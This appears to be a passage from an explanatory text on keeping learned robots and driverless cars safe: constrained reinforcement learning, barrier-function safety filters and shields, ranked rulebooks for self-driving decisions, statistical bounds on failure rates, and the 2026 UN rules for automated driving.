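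### Assembling a gear with less force

In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested constrained learning on a real robot arm that had to slide a gear onto a shaft and mesh its teeth. The reward included one bonus for the sub-goal of engaging the gear and another for finishing the task. The constraint allowed the contact force to exceed 15 newtons, roughly the weight of 1.5 kilograms, in up to 0.2% of the training samples.

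Their method adds to the Lagrangian a second penalty that grows with the square of any excess over the limit. One version also adjusts λ according to how fast the cost is changing, to damp the swings. The team trained the policies in simulation and used them on the arm without further training.

| Training method | Success rate | Mean peak force (N) | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 30% | 53.4 | 9.1 |
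| With the limit | 80% | 28.7 | 11.3 |
| With the limit and damping | About the same | 21.5 | 9.3 |

The success rates come from 20 tests, but the forces and times come only from successful attempts, of which plain PPO had six. The limit improved safety without lowering the success rate here. Pushing less hard may have helped the gear slide into place instead of jamming, though the experiment did not test this explanation.

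The average peak force was still well above 15 newtons. The limit permits this because it restricts how often the force exceeds the threshold, not by how much. The force can be any size for 0.2% of the time, or about 0.02 seconds of an 11-second attempt. This may be acceptable for a gear, but the designer of a robot that guides someone's sore arm into a sleeve would need to limit the peak force itself.

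During training, constrained learning needs a way to measure the quantity being limited, which a simulator can easily provide. A frozen policy doesn't need this measurement, but then nothing enforces the limit on the machine. Ding and colleagues call their constraints soft and say the results on a real robot depend heavily on an accurate simulator.

The results also vary between training runs. On a simulated four-legged robot, the damped version met all three of its limits on average over five runs, but two of those runs clearly broke at least one limit. Neither version met the strictest torque limit tested, which allowed violations in only 0.001% of samples. On this task, the constrained policies earned slightly more reward than plain PPO, while those from an older constrained method earned about 6% less.

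### Overriding an unsafe action

A program can check the policy's actions while the machine is running, instead of relying on what the policy learned. *Learning When to Act* (2026) compares the two approaches for simulated agents that choose how long to wait between control commands. When a predicted violation only added a Lagrangian penalty, actual violations remained at 7.95% for a pendulum and 35.4% for a four-rotor drone. When the program overrode the agent's choice, there were no violations, but this result follows from how the simulated system worked and is not independent evidence of safety.

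Researchers call such a program a shield or safety filter. The learned policy chooses an action first, and the filter replaces that action only if it is unsafe. Distelzweig and colleagues' hybrid planner works in the opposite order, using the learned policy only if the rules offer no acceptable plan.

Many filters use a control barrier function, h, which gives each state a number that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative outside it. The filter allows an action only if

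h(s_{t+1}) ≥ (1 − η)h(s_t)

where η is a number between 0 and 1. If h is 0.5 and η is 0.2, the next value must be at least 0.4, and the one after that at least 0.32. The machine can approach the boundary, but multiplying a positive number by 0.8 never makes it negative. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays there, a property that *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) calls forward invariance. If the policy's action fails the test, the filter usually substitutes the closest action that passes.

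Take a car approaching a stationary lorry. A car travelling at speed v with braking b needs a distance of v²/(2b) to stop, so a suitable barrier function is

h = D − v²/(2b)

where D is the distance to the lorry. At 10 metres per second with braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres. With η at 1, the filter overrides any action that would leave less than the stopping distance. At 10.5 metres from the lorry, driving on for another tenth of a second would leave 9.5 metres, so the filter brakes.

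A smaller η makes the filter act earlier and more gently. At 12 metres, h is 2, so with η at 0.2, h must still be at least 1.6 a tenth of a second later. Continuing at the same speed would reduce h to 1, but braking at about 3 m/s² is enough to keep it at 1.6.

The distance D alone would not work as a barrier function, because a car five metres from the lorry and travelling at 10 metres per second has a positive D but cannot stop in time. *Activated Backstepping with Control Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a filter's success depends on a valid barrier function, meaning that every state the function treats as safe must offer at least one action that passes the test.

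The calculation also has to include delay. If the brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 5 metres before slowing and needs 15 metres in all. A filter that left out the delay would start braking at 10 metres, and the car would hit the lorry at about 7 metres per second (25 km/h). A wet road that halved the available braking would have the same result, since the car would need 20 metres and the filter would still start braking at 10. *Safe and Stable Connected Cruise Control for Connected Automated Vehicles* (2024) presents a barrier-based controller for vehicles that respond late to commands.

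### Filters on a car, a robot arm and a delivery robot

Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, tested a safety filter on a full-size car close to the limit of its tyres' grip. They trained a neural network to estimate whether the car could still stay within the track's boundaries, given its movement, the shape of the track and the assumed friction. At each step, the filter predicts the results of 129 possible actions and takes the acceptable one closest to the driver's or racing program's command. If none is acceptable, it uses a trained recovery policy.

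The car stayed between the boundaries in every session, whether a racing program was in control or a professional driver was trying to approach the edge. Its acceleration reached 0.99 g, about the most that ordinary tyres can manage on a dry road. With the same racing program, lap times varied by 3.1% across three versions of the filter, but this does not measure how much time the car lost by having a filter.

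The filter measures the margin from the car's centre of gravity, so the outer wheels could cross the boundary while the car still counted as safe. It also needs a reasonable estimate of friction. If the estimate is too high, the filter will overestimate what the car can recover from. Sahin and colleagues present their results as evidence, not proof, because a trained network only approximates the true safe set.

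For a robot arm, the shield also has to find the object it must avoid. Agarwal and Raghunathan (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, added a shield to π0.5, a later version of the general-purpose policy π0. A language model identifies an object in the scene that the robot should not touch. Cameras then locate and track the object, and the shield keeps the gripper, wrist and forearm away from it. This partly solves the problem of the vase that the designer forgot, because nobody has to list the vase in advance, but the language model still has to identify it.

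On a real arm, with a person moving a bottle or box across its path, the results over 16 attempts were as follows.

| | Touched the obstacle | Completed the task |
|---|---|---|
| Without the shield | 11 | 13 |
| With the shield | 3 | 11 |

The difference in contacts is large enough to be convincing even with so few attempts, but the difference in completed tasks could easily be chance. In simulation, where the researchers counted any disturbance of more than a millimetre as a collision, the shield reduced the share of episodes with a collision from 66% to 27%.

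Much of the remaining risk came from perception. When the obstacle moved 300 millimetres, the shielded robot disturbed it in 30% of episodes if the shield still used the obstacle's original position, 22% if it tracked the obstacle by camera and 18% if the simulator supplied the exact shape and motion. In six of 624 episodes, the shield guarded the wrong object. The shield also didn't cover the elbow or upper arm, and when it could find no safe action, it let the policy's original action through.

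*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) reports that a small delivery robot completed all ten test courses using a planner with a learned filter, while the best planner without one completed seven. The barrier value sometimes fell slightly below zero, where the guarantee no longer applied, but the robot still avoided collisions because the designers had also left a physical margin around each obstacle. Filters can also work at much higher speeds. In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), a filter enforced limits on altitude, g-force and position on a modified F-16 fighter jet.

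### What a filter costs

A filter that only avoids danger can prevent useful behaviour. In simulated races with small cars, *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares such a filter with one that also accounts for overtaking and staying ahead. Both kept about 98% of races safe. With the first filter, the car averaged one overtake per race because it got stuck behind slower cars, while with the second it averaged 9.6 and finished two laps about 13% faster. Much of the lost performance therefore came from the filter's design rather than from the need to keep the car safe.

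A shield also leaves the reward unchanged. If a robot has learned to reach for a cup behind a glass, the shield can stop its arm short of the glass, but the policy may keep trying the same route. In Agarwal and Raghunathan's simulated tests with stationary obstacles, the robot avoided the obstacle but failed the task in 1.5% of episodes without a shield and 21.9% with a shield over several parts of the arm. Overall success stayed at about 60% because many attempts that would have disturbed the obstacle without the shield succeeded without disturbing it.

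If the filter is active during training, the learning algorithm has to record the action the machine took, which may differ from the one the policy proposed. Suppose the policy proposes driving on towards a lorry and the filter brakes. If the algorithm credits the safe result to driving on, the policy learns that driving towards a lorry is harmless. It may then be more dangerous than an ordinary policy if the filter fails.

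### Passing a cyclist with ranked rules

Cost limits and filters don't determine what a car should do when every option breaks some rule. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) describes how the self-driving company nuTonomy approached this problem. Each rule scores how badly an outcome breaks it, with 0 meaning not at all. A speed rule might count the seconds spent above the limit. A rule against harming people might measure the energy of an impact, so that a car that can't avoid hitting someone still slows down as much as possible.

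A rulebook ranks these rules. If every rule ranks above or below every other, the planner compares two outcomes by finding the highest-ranked rule on which they differ, and chooses the outcome that breaks it less.

Suppose a car comes up behind a slow cyclist on a road with a solid centre line. In the table, the most important rule is on the left, and a 1 marks a violation.

| Option | Collision | Passing too close | Staying stuck | Crossing the line |
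|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Squeeze past in the lane | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line, road clear | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cross the line, car coming | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The car crosses the line to pass the cyclist when the road is clear, but stays behind when another car is coming, however long that takes. If the rewards were added together instead, a long enough delay could outweigh safety. For example, with a penalty of 5 for passing too close and 0.1 for each second of delay, squeezing past would become the better choice once the expected wait exceeded 50 seconds. CaRL's multiplied penalties reduce the reward for progress while the car is breaking a rule, but they don't rank one rule above another.

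The order of the lower rules also matters. If crossing the line ranked as worse than staying stuck, the car would never pass the cyclist, so simply putting progress last is too crude. In one example, Censi and colleagues rank the rule against being blocked above the rule on keeping to the lane, and put path length at the bottom. They also propose a common rulebook with local additions, because countries differ on whether a driver may cross a solid line to pass a cyclist.

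One weakness of a strict ranking is that it ignores amounts. If the top rule measured the probability of a collision, the car would never drive, because every trip carries some risk. Designers can avoid this by counting a rule as satisfied beyond some threshold, as Censi and colleagues do for the distance to an obstacle. But for collisions, setting the threshold means deciding how much risk is acceptable, a decision that Knox and colleagues' indifference test also makes explicit.

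Censi and colleagues tested how ranking collisions affects a planner for a Renault Zoe. They simulated two vehicles suddenly appearing about 12 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop. When all collisions counted equally, the planner swerved into the opposite lane, where the car would have more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle more slowly. When collisions that were the car's fault ranked as worse, the planner kept it in its lane, even though it would hit a vehicle coming the wrong way at a higher speed. They argue that regulators, not engineers alone, should set these priorities after public debate.

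A rulebook can rank outcomes correctly only if the planner predicts them correctly, including what other road users will do. A planner that underestimates the speed of an oncoming car may treat a path that leads to a head-on collision as clear. Writing the rules also takes work. nuTonomy's software used about 15 rules for a limited area, and the researchers estimated that covering all of Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including one against scaring farm animals. The tests show that changing the ranking changes the planned path as intended, but they don't measure whether rulebooks reduce accidents.

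### How many miles without a death

A constraint, filter or rulebook may rest on a mistaken assumption, so developers also need to know how often the finished machine fails. If it fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about

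3/n

For the delivery robot's ten successful runs, this gives 30%, or 26% with the exact formula, so a robot that failed a quarter of the time could plausibly have produced the same result. A household robot that delivered 600 hot drinks without a spill could still have a spill rate of 0.5%, or one spill every 20 days at ten drinks a day.

Deaths on the road are far rarer. Human drivers in the US have averaged about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in recent years. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does no worse, its developer would need about 250 million miles without a death. Cruise's cars had covered roughly five million miles by October 2023. Even with no deaths, that distance would show only that the death rate was below 60 per 100 million miles, at the same level of confidence.

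A car twice as safe as human drivers could also fail this test by bad luck, because it would have only a 22% chance of driving 250 million miles without a death. After one death, the upper bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the developer would need about 395 million miles in total.

The United States and China together had about 8,000 driverless taxis in 2025, according to *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, an AFP story in The Korea Herald. If each drove 100 miles a day, they would cover 250 million miles in about ten months. But these cars belong to several companies and use different software, so the total is not a test of one system. A major software change can also make earlier miles less relevant. The trials are not fully independent either, because a fault may be present in every car running the same software. Miles on quiet roads also tell us little about busy junctions.

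### Adding other evidence

Simulation can provide more experience of rare situations. Suppose a child runs out between parked cars once in every million miles. If the car avoids the child in 3,000 varied simulations, the upper bound on its failure rate is about one in 1,000, or at most one such collision per billion miles. Encountering 3,000 real cases would take three billion miles of driving. But this bound holds only if the simulator is accurate and the estimate of how often children run out is right. Bahnam and colleagues' simulator predicted their drone's lap times well but not its crash rate. Developers also have to think of each situation to simulate, and few would have listed the sequence of events that left a pedestrian under the Cruise taxi.

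Staged deployment limits harm while the developer gathers evidence about safety. A developer might start with a few cars at low speed in one district, with a person ready to take over, and add cars, streets and bad weather only after enough driving without serious trouble. Near misses and minor collisions provide evidence much sooner than deaths. However, a car that rarely scrapes a bumper isn't necessarily good at avoiding fatal crashes, so the developer has to justify using minor incidents to predict fatal ones.

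A safety case brings this evidence together. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an article by a law firm, describes it as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to put on the market. The claim that a car will stop for a cyclist at night might depend on the range of its sensors, the delay in its brakes and its results in simulation and on a test track. This lets a reviewer ask what happens if one of these is wrong, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will ask the right question, and the manufacturer usually writes the case.

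### The UN rules on automated driving

Safety cases are central to the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which a forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted on 24 June 2026. WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that manufacturers must have audited safety management systems, show that their simulations are credible, and test on tracks and real roads. They must also record safety data and monitor the cars after deployment. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of one version of the rules, adds that manufacturers must document a comprehensive safety case.

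The forum adopted identical rules under two international agreements. According to The Korea Herald, countries in the 1958 agreement will accept vehicles approved in one another's territories without further checks. The United States, Canada and China belong to the 1998 agreement, which doesn't require this.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. WAM gave a date about a month after adoption, while a UNECE official told AFP he expected January 2027. The 1958 agreement gives governments six months to object to a new regulation, which fits the later date better. The rules were therefore probably not yet in force under that agreement in early October 2026.

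The regulations require a car to drive at least as well as a competent human driver and to pose no unreasonable risk, but Sidley notes that they set no single performance figure that a car must meet. A manufacturer doesn't have to drive 250 million miles before selling a car. The FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules the start of an evolving framework rather than a definitive validation of the technology in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*. This makes monitoring after deployment especially important, because only cars already in use are likely to cover enough miles to show how often they kill people.
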